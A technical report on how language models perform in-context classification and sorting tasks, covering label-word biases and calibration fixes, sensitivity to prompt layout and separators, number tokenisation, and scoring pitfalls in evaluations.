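The order scores don't show how many lists came out completely sorted, because an unsorted list can still score close to 1. Each score is 1 minus the average of two error rates, one for neighbouring pairs and one for all pairs. If two neighbouring numbers are swapped in an otherwise sorted list of 256, those rates are 1/255 and 1/32,640, and the list scores 0.998, although a sorting check would label it unsorted.

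The models were better at putting items in order than at keeping all of them. As lists got longer, the models dropped items and added new ones. With up to eight items, the differences between models were not statistically significant, so lists of five would probably not have shown a significant difference either.

In one of Herbold's tasks, models had to sort number words such as "one" and "three-thousand" alphabetically. o3-mini often converted the words to numbers and sorted those instead, so the list it returned no longer contained the original items. DeepSeek-r1 sometimes did the same after correctly stating that the order should be alphabetical. Models that did not reason before answering avoided this mistake. A few-shot sorting check could go wrong in the same way if the items have a familiar order other than the one used to label the lists.

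However, reasoning helps when a task requires many small checks. *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025) includes a task in which the model picks out the items that meet a condition and then puts them in order. On the harder of two conditions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet selected the right items in 2 of 100 trials without extended reasoning and in 98 with it. GPT-5 made no errors on either condition. Four comparisons of ordinary numbers should be easy for such models once they know what to check.

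### A leaning towards ordered output

Language models also tend to produce ordered sequences whether or not they have carried out the steps of sorting. La Malfa, Weinhuber and colleagues (2024), in *Code Simulation Challenges for Large Language Models*, gave models the code of eight sorting algorithms and asked them to simulate it on lists of 10 to 40 numbers. GPT-3.5 Turbo often got the right result for well-known algorithms such as insertion sort. It followed the steps of less common algorithms but failed even on short lists.

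On long lists, GPT-3.5 Turbo stopped simulating the sorting code and just wrote out the numbers in order, which made it accurate even with 40 numbers. La Malfa and colleagues call this "lazy execution". In a later version of the work, *Code Simulation as a Proxy for High-order Tasks in Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4 and GPT-4o did better with the sorting code on harder problems, where a model that carried out every step should have done worse.

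This tendency could affect a sorting check if the model writes out the list before answering. The model might put a swapped pair back in order while copying and then report that the list is sorted. Herbold's benchmark includes already sorted lists, which the models only had to repeat, but it doesn't test whether they can copy a nearly sorted list exactly, which would be more revealing.

### Do examples teach sorting or only point to it?

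*Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) argues that examples often help GPT-3 locate a task it learned in training, rather than teaching it a new one. For instance, a few translated sentences can't teach a model French, so it must have learned the vocabulary and grammar in training. If this is right, a clear instruction should work as well as examples.

Their evidence is a single test of French-to-English translation on two GPT-3 models. They measured quality with BLEU, which scores the overlap with a reference translation.

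| Prompt | Examples | Babbage | Curie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format from the GPT-3 paper | 10 | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Names of the two languages and colons | 0 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| The same | 1 | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| The same | 10 | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| Sentence introducing a masterful translator | 0 | 26.5 | 32.9 |

For each model, at least one prompt without examples beat the standard ten-example prompt. Adding one example to the simple format lowered the score by more than 5 points. Reynolds and McDonell found that the models treated the example as part of a continuing story, so its content appeared in the translation. They expected more examples to reduce this problem, and with ten the score recovered.

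A small test posted online checked an earlier claim that few-shot prompts work badly for sorting lists. OpenAI's davinci-002 sorted five-item lists well with any prompt. On ten-item lists, it was right about 60% of the time without examples but only about 25% with 32 examples. A prompt written as Python code did no better than a plain one. The experimenter concluded that the earlier claim mostly did not replicate. The base version of Mixtral 8x7B showed no clear difference between prompts at any list length, and its accuracy dropped below 100% only on lists of about 40 items.

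The davinci-002 result partly supports Reynolds and McDonell. The model could already sort, and the examples added nothing useful. But Reynolds and McDonell expected many examples to be safer than one, and here 32 examples made the model's sorting considerably worse. The prompt would have contained 640 numbers before the query, and the model may have copied some of them into its answers. Counting how many of the wrong numbers came from the examples would test this.

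Very long prompts can also interfere with sorting. In an example from *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation* (2024), two models sorted ten words correctly with 16,000 tokens of context. With 128,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-70B left out two words and repeated two others, and Qwen2-72B stopped after eight. This is one problem chosen as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such failures are.

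None of these results can show whether examples can teach a new rule, because the models could already sort. A sorting check with an invented order of letters would better test Reynolds and McDonell's view that examples only locate tasks a model has already learned. If they are right, the model should detect that the labels depend on some order but still fail on pairs of letters whose ranking it has to infer.

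## Label words a model prefers before it sees any example

A language model can learn the rule behind a set of examples and still score 50%, because it prefers one label word so strongly that it gives the same answer to every query. In a sorting check, for instance, it might answer False for every list. This preference, which does not depend on the query, is called a label prior. The probabilities of the label words can often distinguish a label prior from a failure to learn the rule, which accuracy alone can't do.

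### How a preference hides learning

For a query x that follows some examples, the log-odds of the label words Foo and Bar are

s(x) = ln [P(Foo | x) / P(Bar | x)].

The model answers Foo when s is above zero and Bar when it is below. The quantity s is the margin from the start of the report, except that a positive value always favours Foo instead of the correct label.

Suppose the log-odds are +4 for every query whose right label is Foo and +2 for every query whose right label is Bar:

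| Right label | Log-odds | Answer | Log-odds minus the mean of 3 | Corrected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foo | +4 | Foo | +1 | Foo |
| Bar | +2 | Foo | −1 | Bar |

The model always answers Foo, so it scores 50% on balanced queries even though its log-odds separate the two classes perfectly. Subtracting the mean log-odds makes every answer correct. A second model might have log-odds of +3 for every query. It would also score 50%, but subtracting the mean would leave zero for every query, so there is no learning to recover.

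A weaker preference also limits accuracy. When half the queries belong to each class and the model answers Foo for a share p of them, its accuracy can't exceed 50% plus the smaller of p and 1 − p. A model that answers Foo 90% of the time can score at most 60%.

### Three biases in GPT-3

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, found that preferences like this explained much of GPT-3's instability. They described three:

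- Majority label: GPT-3 favoured the label that appeared most often in the prompt. With a single example, it often just repeated that example's label.
- Recency: it favoured labels near the end of the prompt. After three positive film reviews and one negative one, the 2.7-billion-parameter version answered "Negative" nearly 90% of the time.
- Common words: it favoured words that are frequent in its training text. On a topic task with 14 equally common classes, it answered "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

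These biases mostly shifted all the probabilities in one direction. With one film-review prompt, GPT-3 gave "Positive" a high probability even for many negative reviews. Raising the cutoff for "Positive" from 50% to 68% would have made it right on 94% of reviews.

The researchers found a better cutoff without labelled data by replacing the query with text that has no content, such as "N/A". After two film-review examples, GPT-3 gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8% for "N/A", while an unbiased model would give 50%. Their correction, contextual calibration, subtracts the log-odds for this empty query, ln(0.618/0.382) = 0.48, from the log-odds for every real query. In practice, they averaged the probabilities over three empty inputs. With eight film-review examples, the correction raised the 2.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 54.0% to 82.0%, but did not improve the largest GPT-3,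 which already scored 95.6%.

### Using the other queries as the reference

"N/A" is not always a neutral input for contextual calibration. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a task that asks whether a sentence answers a question. When "N/A" replaces both the question and the sentence, the two texts match, which pushes the model towards yes. On this task, contextual calibration lowered the accuracy of Google's PaLM 2-S from 81.2% to 56.9%.

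Their alternative, batch calibration, uses the queries themselves. With two labels, it subtracts the mean log-odds of M unlabelled queries:

s(x) − (1/M) Σ s(xᵢ).

It raised PaLM 2-S's average accuracy over 13 tasks from 66.2% to 74.4%, and about 10 queries were enough for a good estimate of the mean.

The method can't work on one query, because the average it subtracts is that query's own log-odds, so the result is always zero. With two queries, it gives one of each label, whatever the right answers are, unless their log-odds are equal. It needs a larger set for the differences between queries to average out and leave the label preference common to all of them.

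The method also assumes that the classes are about equally common. Suppose the log-odds in the earlier example vary around +4 and +2 with a standard deviation of 0.5. With balanced classes, the mean is 3 and the corrected answers are about 98% accurate. If 90% of the queries belong to Foo, the mean rises to 3.8 and about a third of the Foo queries fall below it, so accuracy drops to 69%, compared with 90% for the uncorrected model, which always answers Foo.

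Subtraction fails when the model ranks the classes in reverse. If the log-odds for Foo are +2 on Foo queries and +4 on Bar queries, subtracting the mean lowers accuracy from 50% to zero. Gundem, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning*, point out that contextual and batch calibration only move the cutoff. Their method also multiplies the log-odds by a fitted factor, which can be negative and so reverse the ranking. To fit it, they hold back some of the prompt's examples and use them as queries with known labels. On a five-level sentiment task, this raised Qwen2-7B's score from 24% to 44%.

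That correction may be too powerful for a test of in-context learning. The factor is fitted outside the model using labels, like the classifier that Bhatia and colleagues attached to a language model, so the final score no longer measures what the model learned by itself.

### Twenty pairs of label words

Guo and Yuan (2026), in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, tested how much the choice of words matters by trying 20 pairs of label words on five models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. Llama-3 and Qwen3.5 write from left to right. LLaDA, its chat version LLaDA-Instruct and iLLaDA are diffusion models, which start with a masked answer and fill it in over several steps. The inputs were sentences from film reviews or a safety dataset, and each condition had 200 queries, balanced between the classes.

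Guo and Yuan speak of label collapse when a model gives one label at least 80% of the time and its accuracy is near chance. The table shows how often each model answered with the first word of the pair after eight examples with alternating labels:

| Label pair | LLaDA | iLLaDA | LLaDA-Instruct | Llama-3 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| circle/square | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| kind/cruel | 100% | 48% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
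| fast/slow | 100% | 49% | 100% | 95% | 53% |
| strong/weak | 49% | 48% | 47% | 59% | 48% |

All five models collapsed on circle/square, and none did on strong/weak. The last three rows use the same pool of film-review sentences, so only the label words differ. "Strong" and "weak" can describe a film, which may have helped. "Positive" and "negative" also suit film reviews, but with those labels four of the five models answered "positive" about 90% of the time.

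Guo and Yuan's counts of collapsed pairs may not hold for other prompts. A close relative of this Llama-3 model scored 92.5% on film reviews in Krishna Kumar's tests, where the prompts included an instruction as well as the examples that Guo and Yuan used alone. Guo and Yuan also mention that a space after the final "Answer:" changed the direction of the bias.

#### Where the preference comes from

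Guo and Yuan computed the log-odds of the two labels for prompts with only a query, to measure which label a model prefers before it sees any example. Once examples were added, 45 of the 100 combinations of model and label pair collapsed onto one label, and in 33 of those it was the label the model had preferred earlier. The model favored the more common word in 7 of the 14 cases where one word was much more common than the other, which is no better than chance, so the common-word bias found in GPT-3 doesn't explain these preferences.

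Examples can also reverse a preference. iLLaDA leaned towards "safe" over "unsafe" without examples, but with four or more examples it answered "unsafe" to every query in all 51 conditions tested.

#### What the corrections recovered

Guo and Yuan then applied the corrections to log-odds from eight-example prompts. In this set, 45 conditions had collapsed, though not the same 45 as above.

| Correction | What it subtracts | Balance restored |
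|---|---|---|
| Contextual calibration | Log-odds for empty queries after the same examples | 16 of 45 |
| Pointwise mutual information | Log-odds for the same query without examples | 4 of 45 |
| Batch calibration | Mean log-odds of the queries | 45 of 45 |

Batch calibration also restored accuracy in 36 of the 45 conditions, to at least 89% in 25 of them. Restored accuracy is better evidence of learning than restored balance, because subtracting the mean usually puts about half the queries on each side of zero even if the log-odds are pure noise. Where accuracy was restored, the model had separated the two kinds of sentence, but its preference for one label had hidden this. In the other nine conditions, the corrected log-odds contained no information about the right label.

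The correction is harder to apply to generated text. When Guo and Yuan built contextual calibration into the diffusion models' generation, it fixed only 4 of 96 conditions, though some of the 96 had not needed fixing. They treat batch calibration as a way to locate a bias rather than a practical remedy, since it needs a whole batch of queries.

With four labels instead of two, batch calibration still repaired 92% of the collapsed conditions, but contextual calibration repaired only 5.5%. The preference without examples also became less predictive, matching the favoured word in 33% of collapsed cases, compared with 25% expected by chance.

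### The order of the examples

Guo and Yuan used four arrangements of the same examples: alternating labels, all of one class followed by all of the other, blocks of three, and a random shuffle. When models strongly preferred a label, the arrangement made no difference, and they answered "circle" under all four.

Weaker preferences could reverse when the order of the examples changed. With "ancient" and "modern" as labels and the examples alternating between classes, three of the models answered "ancient" at least 93% of the time. With the two classes grouped, all five answered "modern" at least 83% of the time. A bias towards recent labels could explain the second result, because the grouped prompts end with a run of "modern". But in alternating prompts, where the last label depends on whether the number of examples is odd or even, some models favoured the last label less. The biases found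 in GPT-3 are therefore not a reliable guide to newer models.

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-3's accuracy ranged from 54.3% to 93.4% depending on the order of one set of four film reviews. Later measurements on ordinary tasks show much smaller effects. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models, including GPT-5 nano, on topic classification, multiple-choice questions and mathematics, using ten sets of examples in ten orders each. Accuracy had an average standard deviation of 1.97 points across orders and 2.25 points across sets. The best and worst of ten orders would typically be about 6 points apart.

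*Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) also found that order was a minor factor in text classification and linear regression. Across orders, the standard deviation of the model's loss was about 11% of its mean.

The order of the examples probably matters more for queries near a decision boundary, where a small shift in the log-odds can reverse the answer. This would fit the decision maps of Llama-3-8B, which changed with the order.

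### Better words or more examples?

Changing the label words and adding examples can both raise accuracy. Marinescu, Cho and Oermann (2025) varied the two separately in *On the relationship between the choice of representation and in-context learning*. They used Llama models with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters to sort sentences into three or five classes by emotion.

To get label words of varying quality, the researchers searched the vocabulary for words that the model gave a high probability on a few labelled sentences. With 10 sentences, the search for the largest model overfitted and returned "biomedical", "malware" and "cloudy". With 70, it returned "fear", "angry" and "happy". They then used these words as labels for new sentences, with 0 to 40 examples in the prompt.

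With three classes, accuracy without examples ranged from 33%, which is chance, to 87% across label sets. Adding examples usually improved accuracy, but the label sets mostly kept their ranking. Sets that began between 40% and 60% gained the most, 15 to 25 points. Sets that began near chance usually gained little, as did the best sets, which were already near their ceiling. For example, with the labels "fear", "angry" and "happy", the largest model's accuracy rose from 84% to 87%.

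Even the smallest model learned from examples in the three-class task. Pan and colleagues had found that abstract labels could give lower accuracy than natural label words assigned at random, and took this as a sign that the models relied on prior knowledge instead of learning. Based on the three-class result, Marinescu and colleagues think the models do learn with abstract labels, but start from such a low baseline that their accuracy can still end up lower.

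Label priors complicate this explanation, because a model that gives "malware" a higher probability than "cloudy" for every sentence would have low accuracy even if it had learned the classes from the examples. Subtracting each label's mean log-probability would help show whether the label sets with low accuracy slowed learning or only hid it.

### From sentences to numbers

A model can also prefer one label word in numeric tasks, and the same log-odds arithmetic applies. For example, swapping Foo and Bar in the decision-map experiments changed the predicted classes of some points. But Guo and Yuan measured their rates of collapse on sentences, and a pair of label words that works well for film reviews may not work for lists of numbers.

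Calibration may also recover less accuracy on numeric tasks. A model's log-odds can separate positive from negative film reviews even when its answers don't, because it learned to distinguish them during pretraining. It has to learn an arbitrary linear rule from the examples, so a score near chance is more likely to be a real failure to learn.

Still, a preference for one label could account for part of a mediocre score. Suppose a model's log-odds are normally distributed within each class and the best cutoff would give 77% accuracy, the same as the averaging method in the idealised version of Wei and colleagues' 16-dimensional test. If a preference for Foo made the model give that answer to three queries in four, its accuracy would drop to about 69%, the score of the largest Codex model.

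Contextual calibration is awkward with numbers because there is no obvious empty input. In linear classification, "N/A" is not a point, and a point in the middle of the range has a correct label like any other. In a sorting check, an empty list counts as sorted. Batch calibration is easier to use, provided that many queries share the same examples and are split evenly between the classes. Random lists in a sorting check would not be split evenly, because most of them are unsorted.

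The closest test on text unlike ordinary sentences is *TriCalRAG* (Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary, 2026), which asked two models, of 14 and 22 billion parameters, whether short stretches of computer log lines were normal or anomalous. Half were normal and half anomalous. Neither contextual nor batch calibration consistently improved the balance of the answers. Subtracting the mean can leave answers unbalanced when a few queries have extreme log-odds. If nine queries have log-odds of +3 and one has −7, the mean is 2, and nine of the ten still get the first label after subtraction.

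Patel and colleagues recommend reporting how often a model answers "anomalous", because the usual summary score, F1, can hide a model's bias toward one answer. F1 combines the share of anomalies found with the share of "anomalous" answers that are correct. On balanced data, a model that always answers "anomalous" has an F1 of 0.67.

### Checking for a label prior

A tester can separate a model's preference for a label word from its evidence about the class by running each query twice, swapping the two label words in all the examples the second time. Let s₁ and s₂ be the model's log-odds of answering Foo before and after the swap. Then (s₁ + s₂)/2 estimates the preference for Foo, and (s₁ − s₂)/2 estimates the evidence that the query belongs to the class first labelled Foo. In the opening example, a query from that class would have log-odds of +4 and then +2, which gives a preference of +3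 and evidence of +1.

Unlike batch calibration, this works on a single query and assumes nothing about class balance. It does assume that the model's preference between the label words stays the same after they are exchanged. It doesn't remove recency bias, because the same class still comes last in the prompt, with a different label.

For a numeric task with two labels, the procedure is:

1. Use equal numbers of examples and queries from each class. Run every query with both assignments of the label words, and repeat the test with the examples in several orders, so that each class comes last equally often.
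2. Report the share of answers that each label received, separately for each assignment, along with any answers that contain neither label. If the model gives the same word nearly every time under both assignments, it has a label prior.
3. Record the log-odds as well as the accuracy. Then pair each query from one class with each query from the other, and count how often the log-odds are higher for the query whose right label is Foo. A constant preference doesn't affect this count, which is about 50% for a model that has learned nothing and 100% for one that separates the classes perfectly. If the interface hides the probabilities, estimate them by sampling each answer many times at a temperature of 1.

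## Prompt layout, digits and answer parsing

The label words are only one of the choices an experimenter makes when turning data into a prompt. The point (64, 24) with the label Foo could appear in any of these forms, among many others:

```
64, 24 -> Foo
Input: 64 24 Output: Foo
[64; 24] = Foo
x1=64 | x2=24 | class=Foo
```

The hidden rule depends only on the coordinates, and both classes share the same layout, so the layout gives no information about the label. A support vector machine receives only the coordinates, as plain numbers without brackets or field names. A language model that has learned the rule should likewise give the same answers in every layout, if it can tell where each number and each example ends. This is harder in layouts such as `64, 24, Foo, 34, 41, Bar`, where commas separate the coordinates, the labels and the examples, so the model also has to work out how to group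 them.

### Equivalent formats, different scores

Models from 2023 often gave different answers when only the layout changed. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, wrote a grammar of plausible formats that varied the separators, spaces, capital letters and item numbering but kept the words. They ran 53 tasks in ten random formats each, with the same examples in the same order. The median gap between the best and worst formats was 7.5 accuracy points, and the gap reached 76 points for LLaMA-2-13B. The gap remained with larger models, more examples and instruction tuning.

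Sclar and colleagues tested a task with four possible labels by comparing the probabilities the model gave to each label. Removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Random guessing would score 25%, so with the colons the model presumably favoured a label that was rarely right. The colons may have changed the model's bias towards certain labels more than its ability to do the task. When the generated text was scored instead, accuracy was higher with the colons (61.2%) than without them (33.2%).

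No format was best for every model. A format that beat another on one model also did so on a second model only 56% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Su, Zhang and colleagues changed only the character that separates the examples in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (2025). They tried 30 characters on MMLU, and for three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, scores with the best and worst characters differed by 18 to 29 points. GPT-4o scored 78.6% with "@" and 33.0% with "?". Its average across the 30 characters was 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, so the question mark alone accounts for more than half the variance.

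Su and colleagues also ran a test closer to labelled numbers, replacing the real labels of customers' messages to a bank with `class_00`, `class_01` and so on. Llama-3.1-8B scored from about 20% to 80%, depending on whether a space or a line break separated the examples. A space hardly marks where an example ends, since spaces also occur inside every message. On MMLU, naming the separator at the start of the prompt raised Qwen2.5-7B's average from 49.7% to 63.9%, which suggests that part of the problem was finding the boundaries between examples.

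#### Is the scoring to blame?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompt templates comes from rigid scoring. They gave seven models the same questions in 12 templates. On a set of science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy had a standard deviation of 28 points across templates when they scored it by comparing the probabilities of the answer options. The standard deviation was 0.5 points when another language model judged the generated answers. For mathematics, a careful rule-based parser gave results about as stable as the judge's, so a second language model isn't essential.

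The results from 2023 partly support this argument. When Sclar and colleagues required the generated text to begin with the right label, the median gap between formats rose to between 12 and 28 points, depending on the model. For the Falcon models, accuracy correlated at more than 0.93 with the share of answers that contained any valid label. The format therefore mostly affected whether Falcon gave a usable answer.

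However, better scoring doesn't remove all of the sensitivity. In a hand-checked sample, Hua and colleagues found that 27% of questions got a right answer under some templates and a wrong one under others. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, also found that a template was rarely best or worst for every question. The interaction between wording and question accounted for 54% of the variability per question, so the average score can stay the same while many individual answers change.

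#### Frontier models

Newer and larger models seem less sensitive to layout. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) added spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around multiple-choice questions. The gap between the best and worst version was 1.6 points for GPT-5 and 3.3 for Claude Opus 4.5, compared with 21.6 for Llama-3.1-8B. They still conclude that frontier models are about as sensitive as open ones, partly because typos and other changes to words lowered these two models' scores by 6 to 9 points. The results for added characters are more relevant here, because a list of numbers has few words to misspell. But those prompts contained no examples, so the test provides little evidence about separators between examples.

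Evidence on numeric data is limited and mixed. Liu and colleagues found that renaming variables had a large effect, while Ding found that the format of table rows had almost none.

### How tokenisers cut numbers

Layout also determines how a number reaches the model. A tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens, may cut a number in several ways:

| Method | 999 | 1000 | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
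| Single digits | 9 · 9 · 9 | 1 · 0 · 0 · 0 | Llama 2, Mistral, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 |
| Groups of up to three, from the left | 999 | 100 · 0 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 |
| Groups of up to three, from the right | 999 | 1 · 000 | The same three models, if commas mark the groups |

When digits are grouped from the left, 1000 begins with the same token as 100. A model that compared only first tokens would therefore rank 1000 below 999. The model needs the next token to determine that "100" stands for a thousand here. *IGC* (2025), which describes a calculator built into Llama 3.1, notes more generally that the place value of a digit in such a token depends on the length of the whole number.

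Splitting numbers into single digits causes the same problem, starting at smaller numbers. According to *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026), the steps from 9 to 10 and from 99 to 100 each add a token in Gemma and Qwen but not in Llama 3. GPT-3's tokeniser was even less regular. It kept whichever strings of digits were common in its training text, so one three-digit number could be a single token and the next could be two.

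Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, measured the effect on addition. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 eight worked sums and then asked for another, with numbers of seven to nine digits. Commas made the tokeniser group the digits from the right:

| Model (March 2023) | Without commas | With commas |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.6% | 97.8% |
| GPT-4 | 84.4% | 98.9% |

Other marks, such as "#", worked about as well as commas, so familiarity with commas does not explain the gain. The errors came mainly from sums whose answer was longer than either number, such as 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536. Grouping the digits from the left gives 830 · 208 · 0 plus 352 · 945 · 6, with the answer 118 · 315 · 36, so the answer's tokens no longer line up with those of the numbers being added. GPT-3.5 got 8.25% of such sums right. In nearly all the others, it wrote the first three digits correctly and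 got the fourth wrong.

That error makes an addition wrong but would rarely matter in linear classification. A wrong fourth digit changes an eight-digit total by less than 1%, so it can change the label only when the total is very close to the threshold. Mistaking 1000 for something smaller than 999 could do more harm.

Tokenisers still split numbers differently. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) lists Qwen models as using one token per digit, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's latest open-weight models have a token for every number of up to three digits. Drawing all inputs from 100 to 999 avoids most of the problem, because every number then takes three tokens in the Qwen models and one in the others, and the first digit is always the hundreds digit.

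In regression, how the tokeniser splits numbers also affects the answer. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) points out that a model that writes 578 as one token has to determine all three digits in a single forward pass. A model that writes one digit at a time can produce the 5 first and use it when predicting the 7.

### How a right answer becomes an error

An experimenter can read a label from the token probabilities or from free text, and each method can go wrong. In all four cases below, the right answer is Foo and the model favours it:

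| What the model does | How the scorer reads it | Recorded answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gives " Foo", with a space in front, 60% and " Bar" 30% | Compares "Foo" and "Bar" without the space, at 0.01% and 0.02% | Bar |
| Gives "Foo" 45%, "B" 50%, and "ar" after "B" 80% | Compares only first tokens | Bar |
| Writes "The label is Foo" | Requires a label at the start | None |
| Writes "Not Bar, so Foo" | Takes the first label it finds | Bar |

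The first error is easy to make because a word with a space in front is usually a different token from the word alone. *Mind the Gap* (2025) reports that published evaluations differ on which of the two they score after a prompt ending in "Answer:". The scorer should use the form that appears in the examples, and the prompt should end before the space. In Guo and Yuan's tests, a space at the end of the prompt could even reverse which label the model preferred.

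In the second case, the tokeniser splits "Bar" in two. The whole word has a probability of 0.50 × 0.80 = 40%, less than Foo's 45%, but comparing only first tokens would favour "Bar", because the 50% for its first token includes other words that begin the same way. Labels such as `class_00` and `class_01` are worse, since they can start with the same token, which then can't distinguish them. The scorer should multiply the probabilities of all the tokens in a label, or every label should be a single token.

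Constrained decoding prevents invalid answers by letting the model generate only text that can still become a valid label. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2025) did this in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* by adding a large constant to the scores of the permitted tokens. They tested models on datasets with 6 to 151 labels and up to 2,000 examples. Accuracy was lower without the constraint, especially on datasets with many labels.

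Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B were tested without the constraint, which could not be applied to Claude. On the dataset with 151 labels, both models improved with more examples, partly because they learned which labels were allowed and gave fewer invalid ones. When there are only two labels and both appear in every prompt, a few examples should be enough to learn this.

Constrained decoding can also hide a complete failure to follow the format, because the model must still output Foo or Bar and will score about 50% on balanced queries. The share of answers that are valid labels without the constraint is therefore worth recording.

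### Thirty-six versions of one test

To find out how much a result depends on such choices, an experimenter can vary several of them together. Suppose the test has a linear rule and 200 queries, each with its own 32 labelled points:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Separator between point and label | `->`, `:`, `=`, `#` |
| Label words | Foo/Bar, red/blue, P/Q |
| Order of the examples | Classes alternate and end with the class above the threshold; classes alternate and end with the class below it; random |

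This gives 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 versions and 7,200 prompts. All versions use the same queries and examples, and half the prompts swap the two label words. No order groups all the examples of a class together, because Bertsch and colleagues found that this lowered one model's accuracy by 25.7 points with 1,169 examples. Nearest neighbour and a support vector machine need only one run each.

The report should give the mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum of the 36 scores, for example "65% on average, standard deviation 5 points, range 54% to 74%". It should also give the share of unusable answers in each version and the average score for each option. Each separator appears in nine versions, so its average is calculated from 1,800 answers.

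#### Format effect or noise?

Some of the spread would occur even if all the versions were equally good. Let pᵢ be the share of versions in which the model gets query i right. With n queries, the standard deviation to expect from chance alone is about

√(Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) / n.

Suppose the model gets 100 queries right in every version, 40 wrong in every version, and 60 right in half the versions. The mean is 65%, and chance alone would produce a standard deviation of √(60 × 0.25)/200, or 1.9 points. If the observed standard deviation is 5 points, the layout accounts for about √(5² − 1.9²) = 4.6 points.

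A shuffle test checks this without a formula. The experimenter randomly reassigns each query's 36 results among the versions, recomputes the standard deviation, and repeats this 1,000 times. If fewer than 50 of the shuffles give a standard deviation of at least 5 points, chance is an unlikely explanation.

The range is harder to interpret because it grows with the number of versions. With a standard deviation of 1.9 points from chance alone, the best and worst of 36 versions would typically be about 8 points apart. If each version had its own queries, the gap would be about 14 points.

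The experimenter can compare two versions chosen in advance with McNemar's test, which Sclar and colleagues used to compare models. The test counts only the queries that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. If one version alone is right on 22 queries and the other alone on 8, the gap is 7 points. Thirty fair coin tosses would split at least that unevenly less than 2% of the time. But 36 versions form 630 pairs, and if each pair disagreed on 30 queries, about ten pairs would differ this much by chance.

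At temperatures above 0, the model's answers can also change between runs of the same prompt. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once, so they could not separate this randomness from the effect of the layout. Running one version five times shows how often answers change when the prompt stays the same, and only changes beyond that rate are evidence that the format affects answers to individual queries.

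Finally, the experimenter can run both the best and worst versions on 200 new queries. A gap due to luck will mostly disappear, while a real format effect should remain.
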